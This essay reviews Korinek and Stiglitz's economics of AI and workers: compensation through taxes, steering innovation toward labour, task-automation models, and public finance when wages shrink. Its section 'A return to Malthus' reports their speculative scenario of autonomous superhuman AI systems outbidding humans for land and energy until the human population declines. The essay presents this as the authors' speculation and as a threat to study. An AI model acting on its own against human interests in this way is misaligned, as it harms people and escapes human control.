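# Korinek and Stiglitz on steering AI progress toward labour

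## Why might AI leave workers worse off, and could redistribution compensate them?

Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have taken over much of humanity's physical labour and then much of its routine data processing, yet wages in rich countries have risen. Each wave of automation left large areas of work that only people could do. Artificial intelligence (AI) may eventually leave no such work, and since 2017 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have studied what that would mean for workers. Korinek, at the University of Virginia, studies the macroeconomics of automation. Stiglitz, at Columbia University, received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2001 and is a former chief economist of the World Bank.

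Korinek and Stiglitz make their argument in three main papers. In December 2017, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) asked whether the people who gain from AI could compensate the workers who lose. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, from February 2021, considers the same question for poorer countries. *Steering Technological Progress* (2026) examines which innovations help workers in the first place. Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) had a draft under that title in April 2020, but it became a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, only in March 2026.

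A factor of production is an input that earns income, such as labour, capital or land. If the supply of labour stays the same, a labour-saving innovation lowers wages and a labour-using innovation raises them. A labour-augmenting innovation lets each worker do more, which can raise or lower wages, since a firm whose workers have doubled their output may want more of them or fewer. The 2017 paper uses "labour-augmenting" more loosely, for anything that raises the demand for labour. Redistribution moves income between people through taxes, transfers or public ownership after the market has paid them. Steering acts earlier, by influencing which technologies people develop and adopt, here to raise the demand for labour. The 2017 paper is mainly about redistribution and treats steering as a fallback for cases where transfers fail.

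### When everyone can gain

Economists often say that technological progress can be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz thought economists were too easily satisfied with this claim, and set out the conditions under which it holds.

If people could insure themselves against new technology before knowing whether they would be workers or inventors, the winners from an innovation would compensate the losers and everybody would gain. Nobody has such insurance. It is hard to write a contract about an invention that nobody has yet described, and by the time AI was definite enough to insure against, the premium already reflected the danger. The innovators, who are the natural sellers of the insurance, would also know more than the buyers, and they would have little reason to work if they had signed away all their returns.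 Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) write in their September conference slides, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, "Behind every great innovation lurks an equally great imperfection in risk markets". On this view, transfers to displaced workers provide the compensation that a complete market would have provided. This is a good answer to anyone who opposes transfers in the name of free markets, but it doesn't settle how much the transfers would cost.

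An innovation raises total output, so the winners gain more than the losers lose. If redistribution costs nothing, the winners can compensate the losers fully and still be better off. But they may choose not to, and then workers who resist the machines, as the Luddites did in the English textile trade, are behaving rationally.

Costly transfers can make it impossible to compensate workers fully. If innovators gain 100 and workers lose 60, but delivering one unit to a worker takes two because of avoidance, administration and weaker incentives, full compensation would take 120, more than the innovators gained. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's well-being, might reject such an innovation if the weights favour the poor enough. Workers also can't count on the gains reaching them eventually. They did prosper in time from the first industrial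 revolution, but partly because the public paid for schooling and factory owners needed schooled workers, whereas owners of sufficiently clever machines would not need them.

In their September slides, Korinek and Stiglitz said the distortions from redistribution were "almost surely" small enough for everyone to gain. In December they still thought this likely, because a government can change patent law, competition policy and much else besides taxes, but they could not rule out that the distortions would be too large. They did not estimate the size of these distortions in either version, so their optimism is a judgement.

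### Where the inequality comes from

One of the two ways AI can widen inequality is through the surplus that innovators earn. When few people have the skill to innovate, or the first firm into a market can keep rivals out, innovators collect rents, meaning income beyond what was needed to get them to do the work. When anyone can enter, competition eliminates the average rent, but a few entrants still make fortunes while most make little. As remedies, Korinek and Stiglitz list taxes on rents, stronger competition policy, public research whose returns go to the public, and giving workers shares in the companies. They doubt that high taxes on the top winners would do much harm, and remark that a 50 per cent tax on Bill Gates's returns above $10 billion would hardly have changed what he did. This is a plausible guess, but they give no data to support it.

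The other channel is prices, especially wages. Software that reads scans lowers radiologists' pay, while demand for AI specialists raises the specialists' pay. The radiologists had no say in the invention and no contract with the inventor. Economists call a side effect that reaches people through prices a pecuniary externality.

### Machines that do the same work as people

To study the price channel, Korinek and Stiglitz use a deliberately stark model. Output *Y* depends on capital *K* and on labour, and labour is simply the sum of human work *H* and machine work *M*:

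*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*)

Korinek and Stiglitz assume in their model that machines are perfect substitutes for workers, that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that each factor earns what its last unit adds to production. The results depend heavily on the first assumption. The two economists grant that AI will complement some jobs but think it more likely, overall, to replace labour, and they use the model to work out what would happen if it did.

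An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose output is the square root of the product of capital and labour, so that each earns half of it, and the economy starts with 100 units of capital and 100 workers.

| | No machines | 44 machines arrive | Capital grows to 144 | 100 units of land in place of capital, 300 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 120 | 144 | 200 |
| Wage per worker | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
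| Income of all workers | 50 | 41.7 | 50 | 25 |
| Income of machines' owners | 0 | 18.3 | 22 | 75 |
| Income of capital or land | 50 | 60 | 72 | 100 |

The stock of capital is fixed in the short run, so as machines add to the supply of labour, capital becomes relatively scarce, wages fall and the return on capital rises. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that when one machine is added, capital gains exactly what existing labour loses, and the new machine's own earnings come on top. With 44 machines, capital gains 10. Of that, 8.3 comes from workers and the rest from the earlier machines, whose earnings fall as later ones are added. Taxing the owners of the old capital 8.3 and giving it to workers would restore the workers' income and still leave those owners better off.

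A tax on the windfall to existing capital does not discourage anything, because the capital already exists and its owners did nothing to earn the windfall. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that the tax is difficult in practice, because a tax office has to tell old capital from new, and a tax that also falls on new capital deters investment.

Over time investors respond to the high return by building more capital, until the wage returns to 0.50. If both capital and machines can multiply cheaply, the economy can grow without limit just by accumulating them, and labour's share of income falls toward zero while the wage stays the same. Korinek and Stiglitz say this "would not be too bad", provided workers care about their own income and not about how it compares with other people's. But whether the wage stays the same depends on what machines cost. In slides for a Washington conference, Korinek and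 Stiglitz (2018) tied the competitive wage to the cost of using an AI machine, which could fall below what a person needs to live on. Each further fall in the price of machines lowers the wage too.

Workers fare worse when production also needs an input whose supply is fixed. The last column of the table shows this by replacing capital with land. With 300 machines, the wage has halved and landowners' income has doubled, and no amount of investment brings the wage back up. How much landowners gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. The example sets it at exactly one, which keeps land's share of income at half. If it is below one, the two inputs are gross complements, and land's share rises as machines accumulate. If it is above one, they are gross substitutes, and land's share falls. Scarce land can also hurt workers as consumers.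 Even if wages hold steady, a worker who competes with rich rentiers for housing near a city centre may end up on the city's edge with a long commute.

But land is also the easiest to tax without side effects, because owners can't respond by producing less of it. In the example, taxing a quarter of the land rent gives workers back the 25 they lost and leaves landowners with 75, up from 50 before the machines came. The paper's strongest result for compensation is that AI that replaces labour can still be a Pareto improvement if scarce factors absorb the gains and the government can identify and tax those factors.

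### Patents as a second-best tool

Where a government cannot make direct transfers between innovators and workers, it can still change the rules under which innovators earn. A patent keeps a product dear while it lasts; on expiry the price falls and workers gain as customers. Shorter patents bring that day forward and weaken the incentive to invent. In a second model Korinek and Stiglitz let longer patents call forth more machines, which lowers the wage *w*, and let the government hand workers the proceeds of a capital tax at rate *τ*. A worker's income, with the number of workers set to one, is

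*I* = *w* + *τK*(*τ*)

Starting from no patents, the government can lengthen patent terms and raise the capital tax *τ* just enough to keep workers from becoming worse off, as long as capital owners do not reduce their capital much in response. Unlike the tax on land, this tax is distortionary because capital *K* shrinks as *τ* rises. In a growth version of the model, the best policy for workers generally maintains some innovation.

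Market forces may also slow labour-saving innovation. As labour's share of costs shrinks, inventors gain less from saving labour and more from saving capital or land. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that this effect may come too late, since wages could still be worth saving on when it becomes possible to replace workers entirely.

### Two routes to unemployment

In these models, wages fall but everybody keeps working. Economists generally reject the idea that automation must reduce the number of jobs, because new income creates new demand. Korinek and Stiglitz accept this argument but see two ways automation could still cause unemployment.

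Employers may refuse to cut wages because pay affects effort. Workers who see the owners' income rise sharply while their own falls may think the cut unfair and work less hard. The firm therefore pays more than the market requires, which economists call an efficiency wage, and hires fewer people. In the extreme case, the market wage falls below the cost of living. Nobody can stay fit for work on that wage, so without public support there are no jobs at that wage.

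The other way AI could leave workers worse off is by eliminating jobs faster than workers can find or train for new ones. The paper's example is farming before the Great Depression. Better methods drove down crop prices and farm incomes. Farmers whose land had lost its value could not borrow to move to the cities, and they stopped buying what city workers made, so both groups suffered. In this account, government spending in the Second World War solved the problem by moving people to the cities and retraining them. When markets fail this badly, an innovation can leave everyone worse off, and even costless transfers may not fix it. This is one of several interpretations of the Depression, and it rests on models that Stiglitz co-wrote.

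Cash alone may be the wrong remedy if work also gives people dignity and purpose. In that case Korinek and Stiglitz prefer subsidised jobs to a universal basic income, though they note that most retired people find meaning without a job. Stiglitz opposed a basic income more firmly in *Joseph Stiglitz & Anton Korinek on AI and Inequality*, a 2021 conversation hosted by GovAI, an Oxford research group. He argued against introducing one for the next 30 or 40 years because the shift to clean energy would need all the available labour.

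### A return to Malthus

The last part of the 2017 paper is openly speculative. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until scarce resources leave most people at bare subsistence. Rich countries escaped this because productivity grew faster than population. Korinek and Stiglitz ask what would happen if AI systems more intelligent than humans acted for themselves, owned by no one, and competed with people for the same resources. Such systems would keep getting better at producing things. They would also keep getting better at reproducing, since the cost of computing power had been halving roughly every two years, while the biology by which people turn food and housing into more people hardly changes.

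At first people would notice mainly higher productivity. Later the AI systems would bid up the price of land and energy beyond what most people could pay. The human population could then shrink without anyone starving, if couples in each generation decided they could not afford children. Humans who enhanced themselves with technology might keep up with the machines while everyone else fell behind. The authors propose barring people from selling their land to AI systems and giving them permanent rights to energy, or an income that keeps pace with its price. All of this assumes that the superhuman systems respect property rights, as the authors acknowledge in a footnote.

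### Cheaper goods and captured governments

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, discussed the paper when Korinek and Stiglitz presented it at an NBER conference in Toronto in September 2017. In the published comment, *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Cowen (2019) complained that most studies of automation look only at production. AI also makes things cheaper, so lower prices offset some of the pay a worker loses to a robot. Because software costs almost nothing to copy, prices could fall a long way, though they would fall less if AI depended on expensive hardware. If prices became very low, a modest holding of land or shares might be enough to live on, and Cowen suggested giving everyone such a stake.

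Lower prices offset some workers' losses more than others', depending on what they buy. Cowen, too, expected energy and possibly land to become the scarce inputs, and cheap software does little for a family that spends most of its income on rent.

Cowen's political objection is harder to meet. In Brunei and Qatar, citizens do little work and live largely on money from the state, while foreigners do much of the labour. The economics would look similar if robots replaced the foreigners. In both countries the middle class is politically weak, and the opposition is "too easily bought off" because those who control the oil can pay potential opponents in advance. Cowen therefore wondered whether a state that redistributes nearly all of national income could remain a Western-style democracy. Two small monarchies are weak evidence of what would happen to an established democracy. Still, Korinek and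 Stiglitz left politics outside the scope of their paper, and how well a tax on land rents compensates workers depends on the government that spends the revenue.

### What to tax when wages shrink

The 2017 paper shows that the money for compensation would exist. How a treasury could collect it is the subject of Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, written for the Brookings Institution in January 2026 with Lee Lockwood, also of the University of Virginia. Rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. If labour's share of output is *s*, and *ε* measures how strongly hours of work respond to take-home pay, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

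*s* / (1 + *εs*)

If *ε* is one half and labour earns 60 per cent of output, the ceiling on tax revenue is 46 per cent of output. If labour's share falls to 20 per cent, the ceiling drops to 18 per cent, and reaching it takes a tax rate of 91 per cent. American taxes of all kinds now come to about 25 per cent of output. Output would presumably be much larger by the time labour's share fell that far, so revenue in dollars need not fall, but the need for transfers would also have grown.

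Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption first. A constant 25 per cent tax on everything people buy works like a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 per cent levy on existing wealth, so it reaches the owners of capital without penalising saving. It would need a rate of roughly 37.5 per cent to replace all American taxes. Next, they would tax rents from land, radio spectrum, orbital slots and perhaps unique datasets, along with monopoly profits where officials can separate them from the ordinary return on investment. That separation is difficult, and governments already tax land much less than theory recommends. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the ordinary return on capital only if a consumption tax ran into evasion or other limits.

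The same reasoning counts against using a robot tax to raise revenue. Such a tax would apply to machines that replace workers, separately from the general taxation of capital. Taxing robots in factories undermines production efficiency, or using the technology that yields the most output from given inputs. Korinek and Lockwood would tax household uses, such as a cleaning robot or an AI subscription, but not business use.

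Their advice changes if AI systems come to own most capital and reinvest the returns in themselves, much as in the Malthusian scenario. Human consumption is then too small a tax base, so the government has to tax the capital directly. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax takes a fixed share of that capital each year, equal to the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 per cent.

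Before any of this happens, they favour public funds that buy shares in AI companies. Such a fund pays most when taxes on wages raise least, so it is a rough substitute for the insurance that workers could never buy. Cowen had listed shares in a sovereign wealth fund among the options worth considering. The worry about Brunei and Qatar applies to whoever runs the fund.

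## Which innovations raise wages in the steering model?

Compensating workers through taxes requires a government that can collect the gains from AI and is willing to pass them on. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz consider a government that cannot do this and can change people's incomes only by changing the technology firms use. They set out the model in a draft of August 2021. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they still list the model's two main examples, factor-augmenting progress and the automation of tasks, and add robot taxation.

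### Two planners and a market

Each person in the model owns fixed amounts of inputs, such as labour, capital or a particular skill, and lives on the income from them. Firms choose how to combine the inputs, and a variable *A* describes the technology they choose. *A* might be the share of tasks that machines perform, or how much research has gone into improving machines instead of workers' tools.

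A social planner who could redistribute money at no cost would choose the technology that maximises output and then share the proceeds. Competitive firms choose the same technology because it is the most profitable. But under competition people keep whatever their own inputs earn, so someone who owns nothing except unwanted labour gets very little.

A planner who cannot transfer money can help poor people only by choosing a technology that raises the price of what they own, and she will give up some output to do it. Suppose she cares equally about a worker and an owner of capital, but an extra dollar is worth twice as much to the worker. She will move towards a technology that favours capital only while each step gives the owner more than two dollars for every dollar it takes from the worker. Firms would continue past that point, because a step that gives the owner two dollars and takes one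 from the worker still adds a dollar to output.

In symbols, let *θᵢ* be the planner's weight on person *i*, *mᵢ* the value to that person of an extra dollar, and *ℓᵢ* the inputs the person owns. Let Δ*w* be the change in what each input earns when *A* rises slightly. The planner stops where

Σ *θᵢ* *mᵢ* (Δ*w* · *ℓᵢ*) = 0

The bracket is the change in person *i*'s income, so the condition says that the gains and losses cancel once the planner has weighted them by need. To make firms stop at the same point, the government can tax the technology at the rate

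*τ* = −Δ*w* · E[*ℓᵢ*(*mᵢ* − E[*m*])]

where E is an average across people that uses the planner's weights. The tax is positive if the technology hurts inputs that belong mainly to people with an above-average need for money. If it helps those inputs, the tax turns into a subsidy. The government returns the revenue to whoever paid it, so the tax changes the technology without moving money between people directly. In the two-person example the right tax is one dollar per step, which is what firms would have gained by going further.

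The printed formula applies when the planner gives everyone the same weight, inputs are counted per head, and the average value of a dollar is set to one. If the weights are unequal, each person's *m* must be multiplied by that person's weight before the comparison. Otherwise, the formula can imply a subsidy where the planner's condition implies a tax.

How much output is worth giving up depends on how firmly one rules out transfers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) contains a model in which AI raises the wages of workers who complement it and lowers the wages of workers it replaces. Taxing the first group's wages to subsidise the second's can leave both better off without reducing output, because everyone works the same amount regardless of pay. Korinek and Stiglitz also hold the supply of labour fixed, so the transfers they exclude would not reduce output in their model either.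 They exclude transfers to get a clean benchmark, and place most real governments somewhere between the two planners.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2019) studied one such intermediate case, in which the government has an income tax whose rate can vary with income and a tax on the firms that a new technology affects. They found that even with these limited tools, technological progress is always welcome and is worth as much as it would be if transfers were free. The planner with no income tax, by contrast, would refuse some innovations that raise output.

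### Why an intelligent assistant can lower wages

Korinek and Stiglitz's standard example of a technology that helps workers is the intelligent assistant. An augmented-reality headset can guide a factory worker through a job that would otherwise take long training, and software can show a call-centre worker how upset a caller is. They usually contrast such assistants with autonomous vehicles. In slides from January 2022, they compare Google Maps, which has enabled millions of people to earn money as drivers, with Waymo's driverless cars, which threaten to put millions out of work.

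An assistant of this kind is a labour-augmenting innovation, and the model's first example shows when such an innovation lowers wages. Let *K* and *L* be capital and labour, and let *a*ₖ and *a*ₗ measure how productive each unit is. Output is

*Y* = [(*a*ₖ*K*)^*ρ* + (*a*ₗ*L*)^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *ρ*). Take *ρ* = −1, which gives an elasticity of 0.5 and makes the inputs gross complements, with one unit of each. Output is then 0.5, and labour and capital each earn 0.25.

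| | Wage if capital is fixed | Wage once investors have adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Labour's productivity doubles | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Capital's productivity doubles | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The first column shows the case in the draft, where each worker's productivity doubles. This has the same effect on the factory as doubling the number of workers. Because the number of machines stays the same, the price of a unit of work falls from 0.25 to 0.11, so each worker earns less than before despite supplying two units. Doubling the productivity of the machines instead makes labour the scarce input, and the wage rises sharply.

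A planner who wants higher wages would therefore steer research towards better machines if the inputs are complements. This could raise wages even if total output did not grow. If capital's productivity doubles while labour's falls by a third, output stays at 0.5, but the wage rises to 0.375 and capital owners' return drops to 0.125.

If labour and capital are gross substitutes, the advice reverses. At an elasticity of substitution of 2, doubling labour's productivity raises the wage by 71 per cent, while doubling capital's raises it by 21 per cent. Korinek and Stiglitz assumed substitutes in the example in their April 2020 draft, but by August 2020 they considered complements more plausible empirically.

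The classification of ride-sharing platforms changed at the same time, from labour-using in April to merely labour-augmenting in August. The April version reasons that the platforms match drivers with passengers. The August version reasons that drivers who spend less time looking for fares can offer more rides in the same hours, which seems to have lowered their returns. The 2022 slides list matching platforms with a question mark. None of these versions includes data on drivers' earnings.

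Korinek and Stiglitz overstate the danger in one respect. They write that an elasticity below one means lower returns to labour, but their equations imply only a lower wage relative to the return on capital. The wage itself falls only if the elasticity is below capital's share of income. If capital earns 40 per cent of income and the elasticity is 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in labour's productivity still raises the wage by 0.2 per cent, while the return on capital rises by 1.2 per cent. Korinek distinguished the two cases in an earlier memo, *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, where he called progress merely capital-biased if wages rise but capital gains proportionately more. In the table, capital starts with half of all income, exactly at the threshold, and its share grows as workers become more productive.

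The second column, which matters more for the case against assistants, shows what happens if investors build or scrap capital until its return is back at 0.25, as in the long run of the 2017 model. Doubling labour's productivity then doubles the wage, so assistants raise wages slightly more than better machines do. Wages therefore fall only in the short run, unless production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as the land in the 2017 paper.

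### Automating fewer tasks

Better machines always raise wages in the two-input model, because machines and people never compete for the same task. In the second example they do. Production consists of many tasks, machines perform a share *A* of them, and people perform the rest. Spreading each input evenly over its tasks gives output of

*Y* = (*K*/*A*)^*A* × (*L*/(1 − *A*))^(1 − *A*)

Capital's share of income equals the share of tasks that machines perform. If capital makes up 40 per cent of all inputs, output is highest when machines do 40 per cent of the tasks, and competitive firms choose that share. The table sets this maximum output at 100.

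| Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Capital owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (market) | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 30% | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| 17% | 88.3 | 73.3 | 15.0 |
| None | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Automating 30 per cent of tasks instead of 40 lowers output by about 2 per cent and raises workers' income by about 14 per cent. Korinek and Stiglitz split the effect of such changes on workers' income into two parts. If everyone's income had shrunk in line with output, workers would have lost 1.3 units. The change in technology also shifts 9.8 units from capital owners to workers, so workers gain 8.5 units overall.

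Reducing the share of tasks done by machines from 40 per cent, the market's choice, to 39 per cent lowers output by only 0.02 per cent and raises workers' income by 1.6 per cent. The market's choice maximises output, so a small move away from it lowers output very little, and a planner who wants to help workers but cannot make transfers will always want to move at least a little. Further reductions lower output by more. Workers' income peaks when machines do about a sixth of the tasks. A complete ban on automation would leave capital idle and workers' income exactly what it was under the market's choice.

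How much the planner automates depends on the weights she gives workers and capital owners. If people value money logarithmically, so that a 1 per cent raise is worth the same to everyone, she automates 30 per cent when she gives capital owners about a fifth of the weight. If she weights the two groups equally, she automates about 45 per cent, more than the market does, because capital owners as a group start with the smaller income. The case for less automation therefore depends on giving workers more weight and on assuming that they are the poorer group. To hold firms at 30 per cent, the government would have to tax each further percentage point of automation at roughly 0.4 per cent of output, the amount that point would add to output.

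These gains for workers also assume a fixed stock of capital. At 30 per cent automation the return on capital is 27 per cent lower, and investors would presumably respond. If they let capital shrink until the old return is restored, the stock falls from 40 to about 26, output falls to 86, and workers' income returns to 60. The policy would then benefit workers only until capital had adjusted. A real economy probably lies between these extremes, since capital responds to its return but not without limit, and the draft has no estimate of where.

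Inventing new tasks for people keeps *A* low in the model, just as holding machines back does. Korinek and Stiglitz take this idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, but they doubt that real inventions fit the equation so neatly. Automation can also help the people who work alongside it. For example, if a diagnosis and advice are each of little use to patients without the other, a machine that diagnoses faster can raise what doctors earn from advising.

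In the 2022 slides, Korinek and Stiglitz add a case in which a limited number of scientists can work on either general efficiency, which raises wages, or automation. An extra scientist in automation lowers wages directly if the elasticity of substitution between machines and unskilled workers exceeds 1/*α*, where *α* measures how much general efficiency contributes to output. At *α* = 0.5, the elasticity would have to exceed 2. Even below the threshold, moving a scientist into automation can leave wages lower than they would otherwise be, because the scientist no longer works on general efficiency.

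This analysis assumes that the market chooses the innovations that maximise output. But Korinek and Stiglitz mention that managers may prefer machines because they are easier to manage than people, even when the machines produce less. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the Stanford economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly argue that too much AI research aims at replacing workers, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the intellectual culture of computer science. If they are right, some steering towards workers would not reduce output and might increase it.

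### What people buy

An innovation's effect on workers also depends on how much sales change, so the same technology can either reduce or increase employment. Suppose labour is an industry's only cost and its workers become twice as productive, so that the price halves. If customers respond weakly, with a demand elasticity of 0.5, they buy 41 per cent more and the industry needs 29 per cent fewer workers. If the elasticity is 2, they buy four times as much and employment doubles.

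Karthik Tadepalli builds a general objection on this point in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (2026). He argues that the effect of AI on labour is a property of the economy and not of the AI, since even automation can create jobs if cheaper products sell well enough. The ride-sharing example and the wage table support him, because the same tool can help or hurt workers depending on the elasticities. But steering may still be possible if the elasticities are known and fairly stable, as someone choosing between research projects could favour industries where demand responds strongly to price.

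Korinek's memo lists demand elasticity, the size of the market and labour's share of the product's value among the things to look for. Labour's share matters because extra spending on home care, for example, goes mostly to the people who provide it, whereas extra spending on cloud computing goes largely to the owners of data centres. Korinek's later article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, adds the relative income of the affected workers, which is the *m* in the planner's condition.

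A planner who cannot make transfers could also help the poor by directing research towards lowering the prices of the things they buy most. If food becomes 10 per cent cheaper, a family that spends 40 per cent of its income on food gains about 4 per cent in purchasing power, while one that spends 10 per cent gains about 1 per cent. But lowering prices this way can also hurt workers. People do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so shoppers' gains may come at farm workers' expense.

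Korinek and Stiglitz described both effects in August 2020 but had not worked them out by August 2021. The section on demand stops after one equation, the section on household budgets has no equations, and both end with the words "to be completed". The 2022 slides still only name the two effects. In those drafts, at least, the advice about which industries to target rests on standard economic reasoning, not on a result from the model.

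### Making workers replaceable

In the model so far, no worker or firm can influence wages. But if only one worker can do a job, that worker can hold out for more money, which gives the employer a reason to choose a technology that lets anyone do it.

Korinek and Stiglitz model how specialised workers are with a variable *η*, which is 0 when all workers are interchangeable, one half when two people can do each task, and 1 when only one person can. Specialised production is more efficient, but specialists can push up their pay by offering less work. The wage equals the amount that would just compensate the worker for the last hour, divided by 1 − *ηα*, where *α* now measures how quickly the wage a firm will pay falls as it hires more labour. If *α* is 0.3, a sole specialist earns 43 per cent more than that minimum, one of two specialists earns 18 per cent more, and an interchangeable worker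 earns nothing extra.

Firms weigh the gain in efficiency against the rise in wages and stop short of full specialisation. Korinek and Stiglitz state that a planner will choose more specialised production the more she cares about workers, but they leave the proof to an appendix missing from the draft. The idea is plausible, and more attractive than limiting automation, because in this case the technology that gives workers more power is also more productive. Some of that gain is lost when specialists hold back their labour, so total output may rise by less than productivity.

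In their draft, Korinek and Stiglitz give the conveyor belt and the standardised procedures of fast-food kitchens as examples of de-skilling. They suspect that many innovations do little for productivity and serve mainly to weaken workers' bargaining position. This creates a second difficulty for intelligent assistants, because a headset that lets a newcomer do a skilled job after a few minutes' instruction helps the newcomer but makes the skilled worker easier to replace. They concede in a footnote that assistants may erode skills and turn people who used to think for themselves into "robots" following instructions, but they do not connect this with their model of bargaining power.

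Employers can also have power over wages, which economists call monopsony power. When an employer does much of the hiring in an area, taking on more people drives up the pay of everyone it employs, so it hires fewer and pays less. In the model, the employer pays 1/(1 + *sε*) of what the last worker adds to output, where *s* is its share of local hiring and *ε* is the percentage by which wages must rise to attract 1 per cent more labour. If *ε* is one, an employer that does a tenth of the hiring pays 91 per cent of what the last worker adds, and one that does half pays 67 per cent.

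The draft's introduction goes further and claims that such employers choose technologies that extend their power. The equations do not show this, because technology does not affect an employer's share of hiring in them, so the firm picks the technology that produces the most from the workers it has. The claim rests on the examples of noncompete contracts and training that is of little use elsewhere, neither of which is a technology in the ordinary sense.

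The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, would put this kind of power at the centre of the problem. Its paper *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames slow wage growth on deliberate policy decisions that favoured employers, and treats talk of technology largely as a distraction. On that view, a government should strengthen workers' bargaining position and worry less about which machines firms buy. The de-skilling model suggests that bargaining power and the choice of machines are harder to separate, because when workers gain power, their employers have more reason to look for machines that take it away.

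## When is steering better than redistribution, and can governments do it?

The 2021 draft considers planners who can redistribute money at no cost and planners who cannot redistribute it at all. Real governments can make transfers, but with some loss, and Korinek and Stiglitz left the best mix of transfers and steering to future research. In the March 2026 version, they report that steering does more good the less efficient the social safety net is. They also report that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefit of steering grows at first, but past a critical threshold it shrinks and the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

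### What steering and transfers each waste

Steering also loses some of the income it takes from capital owners, and the share lost grows as steering goes further. In the task-automation example, competitive firms automate 40 per cent of tasks. Holding them to 39 per cent takes about 1 unit of income from capital owners, and 98 per cent of it goes to workers. Holding them to 30 per cent takes 10.6 units and gives workers 8.5, a loss of 20 per cent. The final step, from 31 to 30 per cent, loses 37 per cent of the income it takes.

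A government should therefore steer until the next step would waste more than a transfer would, and use transfers for the rest. It should reduce automation to about 37.5 per cent if transfers lose 10 per cent, and to about 32 per cent if they lose 30 per cent. These figures again hold the capital stock fixed, which makes steering look better than it is.

Steering stops being worthwhile once labour earns little, as a simpler hypothetical example shows. Suppose output is 100 units, a steering policy raises wages by 10 per cent but reduces output by 2 units, and 30 per cent of any transfer is lost before it reaches recipients.

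| Labour's income | Workers' gain from steering | Wasted by steering | Wasted by a transfer that gives workers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 47 | 4.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |

Steering is cheaper than redistribution when labour earns 60. When labour earns 10, steering costs 2 units to give workers 1. The two policies cost the same when labour earns about 47. If transfers lost half of the money, steering would remain cheaper until labour's earnings fell to 20.

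This case shows only the decline. The benefit can rise first because a given gain matters more to people as they get poorer. Suppose workers also receive 20 units in transfers, and the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to the square of their income. A 10 per cent wage rise is worth a third more to them when wages total 20 than when wages total 60. If wages drop to 5, the same percentage rise is worth 15 per cent less than at 60, because it adds only half a unit.

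### From jobs for everyone to income without work

In April 2020, Korinek and Stiglitz started from the premise that everyone able to work should have a well-paid job. They thought large transfers would be "very difficult" to sustain politically, and that jobs gave people identity, pride and meaning as well as income. In his memo on steering, Korinek quoted an estimate that paying every American adult $10,000 a year would cost about $2.5 trillion, well over half the federal budget at the time. By August 2021, they had removed the premise from the abstract but kept it in the introduction, and had changed "very difficult" to "may be difficult".

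Korinek goes much further in his article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, where he thinks society should gradually phase out work if machines come to do almost everything for less than it costs to keep a worker alive. He says steering towards jobs would "buy time" to build institutions that give people an income without a job. His main suggestion is a Seed Universal Income, a payment that grows automatically with income from sources other than labour.

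Suppose the payment is a tenth of non-labour income. In an economy with an output of 100, where labour earns 60, the scheme distributes 4. If output doubles and labour's income falls to 20, it distributes 18. The scheme starts small while most people still live on wages, and nobody has to forecast when wages will stop supporting them. But a fixed share may not be enough. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, as AI becomes more productive, keeping a given split between the workers it helps and the workers it replaces requires a higher tax rate.

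### Work that people like

Korinek and Stiglitz had already given steering a purpose besides raising wages. In the 2021 draft, a person's well-being is

*U* = *u*(*c*) + *v*(*A*) × *ℓ*

where *c* is consumption, *ℓ* is the labour the person supplies, and *v* measures how pleasant that labour is under technology *A*. Firms ignore *v*. Workers in the model supply the same labour whatever the job is like, so an employer who makes the work miserable doesn't have to pay more for it. A planner would give up some output for better jobs, and would subsidise technologies that make work more satisfying or give workers more control over their schedules.

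How much output the planner gives up depends on how poor the workers are. Suppose a technology lowers a worker's pay by $1,000 a year but makes the job more pleasant, which the worker values as much as a 3 per cent rise in income. For someone living on $20,000, the pay cut is 5 per cent of income, so the technology leaves them worse off. If the same person also receives a basic income of $40,000, the cut is 1.7 per cent and the technology leaves them better off. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that steering should give more weight to the quality of work as transfers grow.

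The assumption that workers never leave a bad job exaggerates the problem, because in practice some do, and employers have to pay extra to fill unpleasant posts. The argument is strongest for badly paid workers with few alternatives, whom Korinek and Stiglitz single out. In the 2026 version, they add that as labour loses economic value, steering should aim more at human well-being and less at making workers productive.

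### The instruments, and the case of the robot tax

Some of the proposed measures need no new law. AI developers already accept slightly lower profits to avoid discriminatory software, and Korinek and Stiglitz think many would also consider workers if someone told them which designs help workers. Unions and works councils could have a say in which machines a company buys. Agencies that fund AI research could ask applicants how their inventions would affect different kinds of workers.

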